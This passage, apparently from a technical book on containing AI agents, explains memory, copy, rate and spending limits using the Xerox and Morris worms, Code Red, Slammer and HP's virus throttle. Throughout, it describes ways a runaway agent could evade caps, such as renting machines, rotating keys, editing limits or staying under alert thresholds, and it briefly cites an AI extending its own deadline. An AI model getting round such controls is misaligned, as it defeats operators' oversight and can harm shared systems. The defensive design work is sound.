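Under TideSand, a delayed command looks to the agent like a slow model, so the agent gets no information about the limit. AgentCgroup reports to the agent what went wrong. Butt would like the kernel to go further and report to programs how much memory they have left, or signal them to use less, before they reach a limit.

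Such a message, like the receipt from UT Austin's supervisor, should help an agent that is trying to do its job. It is still unclear whether models respond by shrinking the job, and Zheng and colleagues leave that question to future work.

An agent that is making a mistake can use the same message to keep going. Suppose the overnight agent has written tests that relaunch the whole suite, and learns that they ran out of memory. It might split the suite into batches that fit just under the cap and keep running the faulty tests until morning. It might also use the cloud key to rent a larger machine, where the developer's limits don't apply. Neither response requires bad intent. The AI Scientist did something similar when it ran out of time and tried to extend its own deadline.

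Hiding a memory cap would achieve little, because a program can find it by requesting memory until something fails, and can often read the number from the control group's files. The kernel enforces the cap whether or not the program knows it, so an operator can be open about hard caps, provided that the ways around them, such as the cloud key, have caps too. Secrecy is more useful for a threshold that only raises an alarm. If an agent knows that a supervisor will alert someone after 100 deletions in an hour, it can make 99 and avoid the alert.

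Telling an agent its resource limits doesn't ensure that it stays within them. *AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents manage changing workloads, used a prompt that gave the agents' limits as four processor cores and 8 GB of memory. The test environment didn't enforce the memory limit, and measured use sometimes exceeded it.

An agent's reaction to a refusal is also useful evidence. Sharma and Shah propose that the component that refuses an action should record a reason code, and that repeated refusals should count towards slowing, suspending or quarantining the agent. They offer no measurements, but the idea is easy to apply. The overnight supervisor could pass a command's first two out-of-memory messages to the model and end the session at the third. If each command had a ten-minute deadline, the agent would spend at most half an hour running the failing command. The supervisor would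 have to count only runs that hit a limit, because almost every agent in Zheng and colleagues' study ran the same tests three times in a row.

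## Limits on the number of copies: the Xerox and Morris worms

A control group counts the processes on one machine. If a process rents a second machine and starts a copy of itself there, the second machine's kernel counts that copy, starting from zero. The overnight agent's limit of 128 processes would allow 2,560 on twenty machines, even if every machine enforced it. The first machine's kernel would detect little more than network traffic.

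On a single machine, every fork goes through the kernel, which counts the processes and can refuse to create another. Across machines, other components have to do these jobs. They have to count every copy, including those on machines that have stopped responding. The machines also have to agree on the count. If the limit is 20 and two machines each count 19 copies at the same moment, both may start one more, which makes 21. Finally, some component has to be able to refuse a new copy, either on the machine that requests it or on the one where it would run.

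Programmers ran into this problem long before AI agents, with worms, which are programs that copy themselves between machines over a network. Two early worms had limits on their number of copies, and both exceeded them.

### The Xerox worms

Around 1980, the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network. Many sat idle at night, running a memory test. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes worms, programs that ran as copies on several of these idle machines. Shoch and Hupp called each copy a segment. In the simplest design, each segment carried a number that set how many machines the whole worm should occupy.

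To reach that number, a segment queried machines one at a time to check whether they were free. When an idle machine replied that it was, the segment sent it a request to restart over the network and load its new program from the segment. Each segment regularly sent its status to all the others. If one sent nothing for too long, the rest removed it from their lists and assigned one machine to find a replacement.

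Every segment therefore kept its own copy of the count, and a worm with n segments needed n × (n − 1) messages per update to keep the copies in agreement. A worm with four segments needed 12 messages, and one with 100 would have needed 9,900. Many of the worms had only three or four segments, which was enough to survive the loss of one machine.

The number of segments was a target, and no separate component blocked copies beyond it. The actual number depended on whether each segment had accurate information about the others, and Shoch and Hupp found several ways that information could be wrong. Some worms reacted so quickly that a single lost message could make them replace a segment that was still running, while others reacted too slowly and died out. Sometimes a faulty link carried messages in only one direction, so one segment took no action while another searched for a new machine.

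A split in the network caused worms to exceed their target size even though each segment followed its rule correctly. For example, a worm might have two segments at opposite ends of a cable, joined in the middle by a repeater, a device that passes the signal along. If someone disconnects the repeater, each segment stops receiving messages from the other, treats it as lost and starts a replacement on another machine. There are now two worms of two segments each, so when the repeater is reconnected, four machines are running a program that was meant for two. In general, a worm with a target of n segments can grow to p × n if the network splits into p parts that each contain a segment and enough idle machines.

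Over a network, a dead machine looks the same as an unreachable one, so a program may end up with too many copies if it replaces silent ones and too few if it waits. Many later distributed systems let a group start replacements only if it can reach more than half of the original members. Two separated groups can't both have a majority, so they can't both grow. Under this rule, a two-part worm could never replace a lost part, because the remaining part is only half of the original.

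### The night of the crashed machines

Early in the experiments, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight on a few machines. They returned in the morning to find dozens of machines crashed. If someone restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm soon loaded its program there and crashed the machine again. The building was large and some of the machines were in locked rooms, so nobody could switch them all off by hand.

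Shoch and Hupp suspected, but never confirmed, that a copy of the program had become corrupted as it moved between machines. Healthy segments somewhere in the building kept trying to add machines, but each new machine crashed before it could join. Because the worm counted only working segments, it stayed below its target number while it crashed about 100 machines. A limit on the total number of attempts would have stopped it after a few machines.

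The researchers had built an emergency stop into the worm mechanism. A separate control program could send a special packet that made every running segment stop, whatever else it was doing. They sent it, and all worm activity ceased. Somebody still had to restart each crashed machine by hand, because a machine with no program running couldn't receive anything from the network.

The stop packet came from outside the worm, but it worked only because each segment contained working code to respond to it. By design, nothing on the network could take control of an Alto away from the program it was running. If the corruption had damaged the code that handled the stop packet in a segment that was still recruiting machines, the packet would have had no effect there. In an earlier experiment on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, stopping the copies depended less on their own code. When a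 program called the Creeper began to copy itself between machines, a second program, the Reaper, searched the network for copies and logged them out.

Shoch and Hupp later added a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network from outside. If a worm grew past set limits, the watcher could automatically shrink it or shut it down. It also logged changes in each segment's state, which helped the researchers work out what had gone wrong. On the night of the crashes, nobody sent the stop packet until people came in the next morning. A watcher could have acted within minutes if it had counted crashed machines as well as working ones.

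They also changed each segment to shut down if it kept having trouble receiving status reports, on the assumption that the segment itself was the source of the trouble. Previously, a segment that lost track of the others would recruit new ones. After the initial test period, the worms ran without fault until someone stopped them, in one case for over a month.

Shoch and Hupp left the disk driver, the code needed to operate a disk, out of every worm program, which protected users' files regardless of how many copies were running. Users sometimes left a disk spinning in an idle Alto, and a stray write could have destroyed their work. Shoch and Hupp knew of no case in which a worm had tried to write to a local disk. In terms of the damage formula, the number of copies got out of control on the night of the crashes, but the harm per copy stayed at one crashed machine with its files intact.

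### The limit inside the Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the Internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. *The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003) estimates that it affected at least one in twenty of them. The worm deleted none of its victims' files, and most of the harm it did came from the number of copies. According to Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm*, it overloaded machines until users' programs failed, and some machines crashed. Administrators cut network links to isolate it, which delayed email by up to several days.

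Morris had included a mechanism apparently meant to prevent this. Soon after starting on a machine, a new copy tried to contact any copy already running there. If one answered, the two exchanged a pair of fixed numbers to confirm that both were the worm, then a pair of random numbers to decide which would quit. The losing copy set a variable called pleasequit so that it would exit later, and the winner kept listening for new copies.

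If this had worked, each infected machine would have settled at one copy, but the number of infected machines would still have had no limit. Orman notes that the worm was meant to restrict the copies on each machine but not the total, and that it had no global information and no point of control. No copy had a count of the others, and Morris had no equivalent of the stop packet.

The check failed even on a single machine. One copy in seven, chosen at random, skipped it and never took part in a coin toss afterwards, so it could run indefinitely. Seeley suggests that this was insurance in case an existing copy had frozen and could no longer answer properly. In *The Internet Worm Program*, Spafford (1988) thinks that Morris wanted to defeat administrators who might run a fake copy to make real ones quit. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991) calls the one-in-seven exception the likely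 main cause of the overload.

Losing copies also took a long time to exit. A new copy tried to infect at least one other machine before it made the check. After losing, it kept working and looked at pleasequit only at the end of each pass through its main loop, and it exited only if it had already tried more than ten words from its list of likely passwords. Seeley calculates that this took at least seven passes and more than 15 minutes, during which the copy would attack at least eight other machines. New copies also started without their parents' record of infected machines, so they kept trying to reinfect the machines that had just infected them.

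The check's worst flaw was that any error during the exchange left the new copy running and exempt from all later checks. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) describes how this could happen when several copies reached a clean machine within about 5 to 20 seconds of each other. None found an existing copy, so all tried to become the listener. One succeeded, and the others failed and became exempt. On a slow or busy machine, the exchange could also time out, with the same result. Every extra copy slowed the machine and made the next check more likely to fail, so the limit weakened as copies accumulated.

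A Xerox segment that lost touch with the others eventually shut itself down. A Morris copy in the same position became permanent.

To separate the causes roughly, suppose that one new copy arrives on a machine every minute, every copy lives for at least 15 minutes, and the check never fails with an error. Without the one-in-seven exception, the machine would hold about 16 copies at any time, made up of the last 15 arrivals and one long-term survivor. With the exception, it would hold about 22 after an hour and 82 after eight hours, because the exempt copies accumulate. On these assumptions, the delay adds more copies than the exception in the first hour, but the exception adds more over a night. Spafford's explanation therefore fits a machine left alone until morning better than one that failed in its first hour or two, when the delay and the errors probably mattered at least as much as the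 exception.

It isn't clear how much of this Morris intended. Spafford argued that someone indifferent to the worm's growth would not have written a limit at all, and that Morris therefore probably didn't understand how the program would spread. Seeley thought a bug might be to blame, but also considered that the limit might have been weak on purpose, as a compromise between spreading quickly and avoiding notice. Either way, the machines became overloaded, and a cap enforced by the receiving machine would still have held.

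### One evening at the University of Utah

Seeley recorded what happened to the central computer of Utah's computer science department, a VAX 8600. A computer's load average is the number of jobs running or waiting to run, averaged here over the last minute. The VAX's was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that time of the evening. A load of 5 noticeably slowed the machine, and anything over 20 slowed it drastically. The times are in Pacific Standard Time.

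| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:49 | The worm infects the machine |
| 21:21 | Load average reaches 5 |
| 21:41 | Load average reaches 7 |
| 22:01 | Load average reaches 16 |
| 22:06 | The machine reaches its maximum of 100 runnable processes and becomes unusable |
| 22:20 | Jeff Forys, at Utah, kills the copies |
| 22:41 | Reinfection takes the load average to 27 |
| 22:49 | Forys shuts the machine down |
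| 23:21 | Reinfection takes the load average to 37 while Forys keeps killing copies |

The machine became unusable 77 minutes after the first infection. After Forys killed the copies, its load took only 21 minutes to climb well above the earlier peak. By then the worm had also infected the department's clusters of Sun workstations, and machines elsewhere were still sending out copies. Forys could kill every copy on one machine, but that did not stop the others from sending more.

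The cap of 100 processes was the only limit in the episode that the worm couldn't get around, because the operating system enforced it. But the cap covered the whole machine, so once the worm's copies had used it up, it shut out the department's own users too. A control group that limited programs arriving over the network to, say, 20 processes would have left the rest for everyone else, although the worm could still have used those 20 to attack other machines.

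Limits on individual processes would have done little, because each copy regularly started a fresh process and ended the old one. Spafford notes that this didn't always work. At Purdue University, he saw some copies that had built up more than 600 seconds of processor time.

Some administrators tried to use the worm's own limit against it by defining pleasequit in their system libraries, hoping that new copies would start with the variable already set. Eichin and Rochlis report that this did almost nothing. Creating a directory with a name the worm needed for one of its own files worked much better. A little over a day after the release, administrators at Purdue confirmed that this prevented new copies from installing themselves, although each attempt still used some of the attacked machine's processor time.

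News of such fixes had to travel over the network that the worm was clogging. At 00:34 Pacific time on 3 November, Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted an anonymous warning that included ways to block the worm. A mail gateway on the message's route had shut down to keep the worm out, and the warning took almost two days to arrive. Spafford's machines at Purdue were so overloaded that morning that he couldn't read the mail explaining why. The Xerox stop packet had also shared a network with the worm it was meant to stop, but that network was still working. An operator who plans to stop a program with a message therefore needs a channel that the program can't fill.

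### Sub-agents and rented machines

Coding agents in 2025 and 2026 commonly divide a task among sub-agents, each with its own conversation and tools. An agent with a cloud key can also start copies of itself on rented machines. Neither requires the agent to break into anything, because the operator supplies the means. The operator can therefore keep the count of copies, and the check that refuses new ones, where the agent can't change them.

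A limit on how many sub-agents each agent may start doesn't limit the total. If every agent, including each sub-agent, may start ten, the first agent and three generations of sub-agents total 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 agents. If sub-agents can't start their own, the total is 11. An operator therefore also needs to limit the number of generations, which is the more important of the two limits.

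A kernel limit on processes may not limit sub-agents, because a harness can run many of them as separate conversations within one process. In the alert system that Trailor described, each investigation started a new process, so a process limit would have limited them. In other designs, the natural place to count sub-agents is the connection to the model, which every sub-agent needs. If all requests go through a proxy that the operator controls, the proxy can count active conversations and refuse new ones. An agent with a key to a second model provider could bypass that count.

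The cloud provider is a good place to enforce limits on rented machines. Providers already cap how many machines or processors an account may use at once. Because the provider keeps a single count and handles every request to start a machine, the machines don't have to coordinate with each other, and a split in the network between them doesn't affect the total.

However, an account-wide cap can cause the same problem that occurred at Utah. If the overnight agent shares an account with the company's customer service systems and reaches the cap, those systems can't add machines when traffic rises in the morning. The agent needs its own account or project with a smaller cap.

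A cap's effect also depends on what it counts. Suppose the developer relies on the agent's own script to keep four test machines working, and the setup program crashes on each new machine. The script finds no working machines, so it starts another every five minutes. After eight hours, 96 machines are running up charges, and the script's count is still zero. The Xerox worm followed the same pattern on the night of the crashes. If the provider enforced the cap of four instead, it would count every machine that was switched on and refuse the fifth. But if the script deleted each failed machine before starting the next, the provider's count would never exceed one. As with short-lived processes, only a limit on total launches would then end the cycle.

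Where no single component tracks every copy, an operator can divide a fixed allowance in advance. An agent with permission for 20 copies might give 6 to a sub-agent and keep 14. The sub-agent can divide its 6 further but can't add to them. As long as something other than the agents issues and checks the allowances, the total can't exceed 20 however the network behaves.

If a sub-agent goes silent, the parent might give its allowance of 6 to a replacement. But if the first sub-agent is still running, there may then be up to 26 copies, which is the same problem as with the Xerox repeater. The parent can safely reclaim the allowance only if the first sub-agent's permission has already expired. Under the rule that Shoch and Hupp adopted for their segments, a sub-agent that can't reach its supervisor should stop. The supervisor should enforce this by cutting off the sub-agent's access, since a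 faulty sub-agent may not stop by itself.

For the overnight agent, the developer could move the cloud key out of the agent's reach into a small separate program, a broker, that rents machines on request. The broker might allow four machines at a time and twelve launches in a night, and record every machine it starts so that someone can shut them all down together. The rented machines would get no cloud key and no access to the broker, so they couldn't start others. Withholding the key resembles leaving the disk driver out of the Xerox worms, but those worms could do only what their programmers had written, whereas an agent can write a program that it lacks. It can't write a valid key, though it might find one that someone left in a file.

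Even a small, fixed number of copies can overload a service they share. When Shoch and Hupp finished a test on as many as 120 Altos, all the machines had to reload their usual program from a few servers. Simultaneous requests could overwhelm a server, so Shoch and Hupp made each machine wait a random time before reloading. Four rented machines that install the same libraries at the same moment send a similar but smaller burst of requests to the package mirror, and if the downloads fail, all four may retry together.

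## Rate limits and the time they leave for a response

A rate limit slows a program down, so it does less harm before a person or another program can stop it. A cap on the number of machines doesn't limit their speed. With a cap of four rented machines, the overnight agent could still send thousands of requests a minute to the package mirror, or delete stored files as fast as the cloud provider accepts the commands.

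### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket. The bucket holds permits, which engineers call tokens, although they have nothing to do with the tokens in which models process text. The limiter follows four rules:

1. The bucket starts full, with b permits.
2. The limiter adds permits at a steady rate r and discards any that would take the total above b.
3. Every action uses up one permit.
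4. If the bucket is empty, the limiter refuses the action or holds it until a permit arrives.

At the start of any period, the bucket contains at most b permits. Over a period of length T it gains at most rT more. A program can't use more permits than that, so

actions in time T ≤ b + rT.

Suppose the overnight agent's limiter has b = 20 and r = 30 a minute. If a supervisor stops the agent ten minutes after it starts to misbehave, it can take at most 20 + 30 × 10 = 320 actions in that time. If nobody stops it for eight hours, it can take at most 20 + 30 × 480 = 14,420. The burst of 20 adds little to the overnight total, but it lets the agent fetch a library and the dozen others it depends on without waiting.

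A simpler limiter counts actions and resets the count every minute. With a cap of 30, it would allow 30 actions just before a reset and 30 just after, or 60 in about two seconds. The bucket would allow 21 in the same two seconds.

The bound also gives the time available for a response. If the developer can tolerate N unwanted actions, something has to stop the agent within (N − b) / r. For 100 actions at these settings, that is 2 minutes and 40 seconds. To allow an hour for a response, the developer would have to lower the rate to about four actions every three minutes.

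These figures depend on what the limiter counts. The overnight agent makes about three tool calls a minute, so a limit of 30 a minute would never affect it. But a single tool call can run a script that sends thousands of requests. When Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, it didn't have to decide on each pod separately. A token bucket at the cluster's control interface, counting each pod as one action, would have stretched the job to at least 66 minutes. The limiter therefore has to sit where the actions take effect, such as in a proxy in front of the package mirror or in the broker that holds the cloud key.

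### Worms that outran administrators

The Morris worm took 77 minutes to make Utah's central computer unusable, which gave people time to fight it by hand. Two worms in the early 2000s show how much the time to respond depends on a worm's speed.

On 19 July 2001, the Code Red worm spread among web servers running Microsoft's IIS software. Each infected machine tried random Internet addresses to find other vulnerable servers. The worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002, *Code-Red*). In January 2003, Slammer, also known as Sapphire, used the same random search to attack Microsoft's database software. It infected fewer machines, at least 75,000, but reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*).

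The number of machines infected by Code Red doubled about every 37 minutes, while the number infected by Slammer doubled about every 8.5 seconds in its first minute. If an administrator had taken an hour to respond to Code Red, the number of infected machines would have roughly tripled in that time. At its initial speed, Slammer would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes. Its actual spread slowed after about three minutes because its copies were competing for network capacity.

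The difference came from how each worm searched. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer or a timeout. Slammer fit into a single 404-byte packet that needed no answer, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Early in the outbreak, each infected machine sent an average of about 4,000 copies a second, and the highest rate the researchers observed directly was 26,000.

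A patch for the flaw Slammer exploited had been available for six months when the worm appeared. Within an hour of the outbreak, many sites were blocking the port it used, which they could do without much harm because few important services relied on that port. This reduced the traffic from infected machines, but Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, concluded that the filters did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. The worm contained no destructive code, yet the congestion it caused disrupted cash machines, airline flights and an emergency call centre near Seattle.

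### How fast a response had to be

Some of the same researchers had already asked how quickly a defence would have to act. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine making ten attempts a second to infect others. They counted a defence as fully effective if it kept infections to 1 percent of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours in 95 out of 100 runs. They used the 95th percentile because luck in the first few attempts greatly affects the outcome. With no defence, the worm had infected 55 percent of vulnerable machines on average after four hours, but as many as 80 percent in the worse runs.

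The simulations compared blacklisting, which blocks traffic from machines identified as infected, with content filtering, which blocks any traffic that contains the worm's code. When every machine on the Internet took part, blacklisting had to act within 20 minutes and content filtering within two hours. Filtering allows more time because one description of the worm is enough to block every copy. With blacklisting, each newly infected machine can attack others until its address is on the list.

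The 20-minute figure follows from the rate at which an infected machine finds victims. There are 2³² possible addresses. If N of them belong to vulnerable machines and each infected machine tries r addresses a second, it finds a victim on average every

2³² / (r × N) seconds.

For Code Red, this comes to 1,193 seconds, or about 20 minutes. If the defence blocks each infected machine sooner than that, each infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out.

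For Slammer, the same formula gives about 14 seconds, which is too short for anyone to identify and block an infected machine. Because r is in the denominator, lowering the rate lengthens the available time in proportion. If every vulnerable machine had been limited to one new address a second, an infected one would have needed about 16 hours to find another vulnerable machine, leaving enough time for administrators who needed an hour to respond.

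Faster worms left little time even for content filtering. If a worm made 1,000 attempts a second, filters had to be active everywhere within two minutes. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences had to detect and react to worms automatically.

### The virus throttle

Matthew Williamson of HP Labs in Bristol proposed a limit of this kind in 2002. His paper *Throttling Viruses* explains that a normal computer mostly contacts machines it has contacted recently, while an infected one tries to reach as many different machines as it can. His throttle therefore limits only contacts with new machines.

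*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a throttle built as a Linux kernel module. The module checks each attempt to open a connection against a list of the five most recent destinations. If the destination is on the list, or the list has a free place, the connection goes ahead at once. Otherwise it joins a delay queue. Once a second, the module releases the connection at the head of the queue, along with any others to the same destination. The new destination then replaces the oldest one on the list.

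The module also uses the queue to detect infection. On a normal machine the queue rarely holds more than a few connections, but on an infected one it fills quickly. When it reaches 100, the module blocks all new connections from that machine. Blocking provides most of the protection, because a program that is only slowed down can continue indefinitely.

If a program tries s new machines a second, one leaves the queue each second and the other s − 1 wait. The queue should therefore reach 100 after about 100 / (s − 1) seconds. The HP team published measurements in the March 2003 issue of Virus Bulletin, using a harmless test worm that could search at different speeds, and they match this estimate closely:

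| New machines tried per second | Estimated time to stop | Measured time to stop | Connections let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 s | 106.1 s | 104 |
| 5 | 25 s | 26.5 s | 25 |
| 20 | 5.3 s | 5.4 s | 5 |
| 100 | 1.0 s | 0.9 s | 1 |

The throttle also stopped Nimda, a real worm from 2001, in about a quarter of a second, after one connection. A version for Slammer's type of traffic took 0.02 seconds and let nothing through.

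Normal users hardly noticed the throttle. In a two-month trial with three people, 97.8 percent of about 82,000 connections went through without delay, and the longest delay, which happened once, was five seconds. A larger or more varied group might have had more trouble, but mistakes do little harm because the throttle usually delays a wrongly suspected connection by a second or two instead of dropping it. The settings have to suit the kind of traffic. For email, the HP team suggested a list of about twenty recent addresses and only one new address every ten minutes.

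Some legitimate programs behave like worms. Virus Bulletin lists web crawlers, network scanners and notification services among the machines that would be hard to throttle. An agent that researches a question on the web works much like a crawler and would fill the queue in normal use. The overnight agent is easier to throttle because it needs to contact little more than the package mirror, the code repository and the cloud provider. If it suddenly contacts dozens of new addresses, something has probably gone wrong.

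The queue alarm needs to change for agents. A worm's queue grows because the worm keeps making new attempts while earlier ones wait. Many agents run one command at a time and wait for the result, so their queue never grows past one. For these agents, a supervisor could instead measure how long the bucket has been empty. If, for five minutes, an agent has used every permit as soon as the permit arrived, the supervisor can suspend the agent.

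Estimates of how much a throttle would slow an outbreak vary widely. Moore and colleagues estimated a slowdown of up to a factor of ten if every machine had one, and pointed out that growth would still be exponential. Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* (2004), estimated a 400-fold slowdown for Nimda, so that a day's spread would take more than a year. The two figures are compatible because the slowdown depends on the worm's speed. Limiting a worm to one attempt a second slows it tenfold if it would otherwise make ten, and 400-fold if it would otherwise make 400. Neither estimate includes the cut-off at 100 queued connections.

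### Slow programs and familiar destinations

A program that contacts one new machine a second never fills the throttle's queue, so in eight hours it could reach about 28,800 machines without setting off the alarm. The HP team accepted this weakness and argued that slower defences, such as antivirus updates, would have time to deal with slow worms.

That answer works less well for agents, which are often already slow. At three tool calls a minute, the overnight agent can delete its colleagues' branches all night without approaching a limit of 30 calls a minute. Lowering the limit helps up to a point, but a limit below the agent's normal pace also slows its useful work. To contain slow harm, the operator needs to cap the total, for example with a spending or step budget, or restrict what the agent can reach.

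Williamson's throttle has another gap that matters more for agents than for worms. It doesn't limit connections to the five most recent destinations, because a worm gains nothing by attacking the same machine again. But a runaway agent often contacts the same machine repeatedly. If it retries a failed download from the package mirror ten thousand times, every attempt after the first goes to a recent destination and passes without delay. The overnight agent therefore needs both a limit on new destinations and a separate token bucket for each destination it is allowed to use.

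A refusal can also cause more attempts. Twycross and Williamson's module counts each retry of the same connection as a new attempt, so a program that keeps retrying fills the queue sooner. This helps catch worms, but if a harness passes every "too many requests" error to the model, the model may respond with another tool call, which adds to the cost. The harness can instead retry a few times, with increasing delays, before passing the error to the model.

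### One allowance for many identities

The designer of a limiter has to choose whose actions to count together. Twycross and Williamson's module keeps a separate list and queue for each source address so it can run on a gateway serving many machines. A program with twenty addresses could therefore contact twenty new machines a second.

An agent can acquire multiple identities. Each sub-agent may have its own session, each rented machine has its own address, and a cloud key may allow the agent to create more keys. If the limiter gives each of k identities its own bucket, the bound becomes k × (b + rT). With twenty identities, the overnight agent could take 6,400 actions in ten minutes instead of 320.

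An agent can exceed its rate limit by switching to new identities, even if it uses only one at a time, because each starts with a full bucket. If it switches to a new key every ten seconds, each key allows a burst of 20 actions and five more from the refill, so the agent can take 150 actions a minute, five times the intended rate.

The remedy is to count usage by owner, so that everything the overnight agent starts, including sub-agents and rented machines, draws on one bucket belonging to the night's job. The total is then at most b + rT, however many identities exist. The broker that rents the machines can link each identity to the job if it also issues all the keys.

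As with the process limit at Utah, one faulty sub-agent could use up the shared bucket and shut out the rest. An operator can prevent this by giving each sub-agent its own bucket as well and requiring a permit from both for every action. After Slammer, Moore and colleagues recommended a related technique called fair queuing, in which network equipment serves senders in turn so that a few machines can't take all of its capacity.

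If the machines can't all reach a shared bucket, the operator can divide the rate among them in advance, as with an allowance of copies. Four rented machines, each with a burst of 5 and a rate of 7.5 a minute, can take at most 4 × (5 + 7.5 × 10) = 320 actions in ten minutes, the same as the single bucket. This wastes some capacity, because a busy machine can't use an idle machine's share.

### Paths without a limit

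The throttle works on the machine that might do harm, so it protects other machines more than the one it runs on. Companies therefore had little reason to install it, and the HP team tested what would happen if only some did. They released the Nimda worm on an isolated network of 16 machines. Without throttles, it infected all of them in about 20 minutes. Throttling four or eight machines made little difference. With 12 throttled, the worm took an hour or more, and with all 16 throttled, it didn't spread.

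This was a hard test because Nimda mainly attacks nearby machines, and a single unthrottled machine can keep attacking its neighbours for as long as it runs. Partial deployment still reduced congestion. Twycross and Williamson report that throttling half the machines cut the worm's traffic by more than half, and throttling three quarters cut it to about a tenth.

Moore and colleagues found a similar pattern across the whole Internet. When three quarters of customer networks had filters running at their borders within two hours, a worm like Code Red still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 best-connected networks kept infections below 5 percent, because most traffic passes through those networks. Filters at the 100 best-connected networks covered about 99 percent of the paths between vulnerable machines, but even they couldn't keep infections below 18 percent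 when the worm made 100 attempts a second. Reacting in under a second didn't help, because the worm kept spreading over the few unfiltered paths.

An agent's operator is in a better position than the Internet's administrators were, because one person can control every path out of the sandbox. The operator can block all outgoing traffic except through a proxy and enforce the limits there. If the limit applies only to the agent's web tool, the agent can bypass it by downloading the same pages with a shell command.

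Model providers' rate limits are a common example of partial coverage. Providers usually cap the number of requests and model tokens a customer may use per minute, and return an error when the customer exceeds either cap. Agent software often has a similar setting. Both kinds of limit slow the agent loop, and the provider's has the advantage that the agent can't change it. But they only restrict calls to the model, so they don't slow a script the model has already written to delete files in a loop, which can run to the end without another call.

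Providers set rate limits mainly to share capacity and control costs, so a large customer's cap can be far higher than one agent needs. Many harnesses wait and retry after a rate-limit error, which is the right response to a busy service but lets a runaway agent continue all night at the highest speed the provider allows. The developer needs a lower cap for the individual agent, and an alarm if the agent stays at that cap.

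An agent may also be able to get around a limit inside its own software. If each copy of the program keeps its own count, starting a second copy doubles the allowance. If the agent can edit the program's settings, it can raise the limit. The HP team had the same worry because some viruses of the time had begun to switch off security software. They suggested moving the throttle into the network, and thought the outgoing mail server was the natural place for email.

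### Requests that do different amounts of harm

A token bucket counts every action equally, so reading a web page and deleting a database each use one permit. The bucket also starts full, so an agent can take its most harmful action in the first second. In the damage formula, a rate limit reduces the number of harmful actions but leaves h, the harm each one can do, unchanged.

One solution is to require more permits for riskier actions. If an ordinary request uses one permit and a deletion uses ten, the overnight agent's bucket allows a burst of two deletions and then three a minute. The limiter has to count the items affected as well as the requests, because many storage services accept one request that deletes hundreds of files.

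Weights have an awkward side effect, though. An agent that is busy with harmless downloads may have no permits left for a necessary deletion, while an idle agent builds up enough for several. Separate buckets avoid this. The developer might choose settings such as these for the overnight agent:

| Action | Burst (b) | Refill rate (r) | Most in ten minutes | Most in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
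| Request to the package mirror | 20 | 30 a minute | 320 | 14,420 |
| First contact with a new network destination | 5 | 6 an hour | 6 | 53 |
| Change saved to the shared repository | 3 | 6 an hour | 4 | 51 |
| Deletion of anything stored in the cloud | 1 | 1 an hour | 1 | 9 |

The limit of 14,420 mirror requests is generous, but each request does little harm, and the mirror's owner can block the agent if it becomes a nuisance. Any one of the nine cloud deletions, however, could destroy the customer database. For actions that nobody can undo, the refill rate matters less than whether the first one goes through.

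The broker can delay deletions, much as the throttle delays connections instead of dropping them. It can accept a deletion request, tell the agent that the request is waiting, and carry it out an hour later unless a supervisor cancels it. This leaves time to stop even the first harmful action, which a token bucket with a full burst would let through at once. The delay helps only if a person or program reviews the waiting requests. A program could check each request against a list of resources that the agent created itself, and immediately release requests to delete those resources. The other requests can wait until the developer arrives in the morning, while the agent continues with tests that don't depend on them.

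Balthrop and colleagues suggested that rate limits could apply to any attack or cascading failure that moves faster than people can respond. They added that throttling requires normal activity to look clearly different from harmful activity, which is also true for agents. Ten thousand downloads in an hour are easy to distinguish from normal activity, but a single harmful deletion is not when the agent's job includes deleting old test data. Slowing the agent down doesn't make that deletion easier to recognize.

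## Spending and step budgets, and the Knight Capital failure

The overnight agent's rate limit still allows 14,420 actions in eight hours. If the developer also sets a budget of 2,000 actions for the night, the bound after T minutes becomes

actions ≤ min(2,000, 20 + 30T).

An agent running at full speed uses up the budget in 66 minutes. Until then the rate limit is the tighter bound, so the budget matters only if nobody responds within that time. Even if each of the 1,440 tool calls in a normal night sent one request through the limiter, the budget would have 560 requests left.

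Limiting the number of actions an agent takes does little to limit its spending. One request can rent a machine that runs up charges for weeks. Model calls also become more expensive during a session, because the harness sends the whole conversation again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, 200 steps send about 20 million tokens in total, while 400 steps send about 80 million. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the increase, but the developer still needs a separate budget for money.

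### Where to count

The kernel has no record of model tokens or prices, and a rented machine runs up its charges elsewhere. Each budget needs a counter close to the spending:

| Budget | Where to count | What the count can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model tokens | The model provider, or a proxy in front of it | Calls made with another key |
| Money | Each provider that charges | Charges from every other provider |
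| Tool calls | The harness | Requests sent by a script within one call |
| Rented machines and storage | The cloud provider or the broker | Later charges for what is already running |
| Elapsed time | A supervisor outside the agent | Work that continues on other machines |

Two budgets with the same name may count different things. Docker's *Budget*, the documentation for the company's agent software, counts all the text in every request towards its token limit, including text the harness resends. Anthropic's *Task budgets* counts each tool result once, so the same number of tokens lasts much longer. Docker's time limit covers only the time agents spend working, so it doesn't run out while a user reads. The overnight agent needs a limit in clock time, because rented machines cost money even while the agent waits.

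### Caps and alerts

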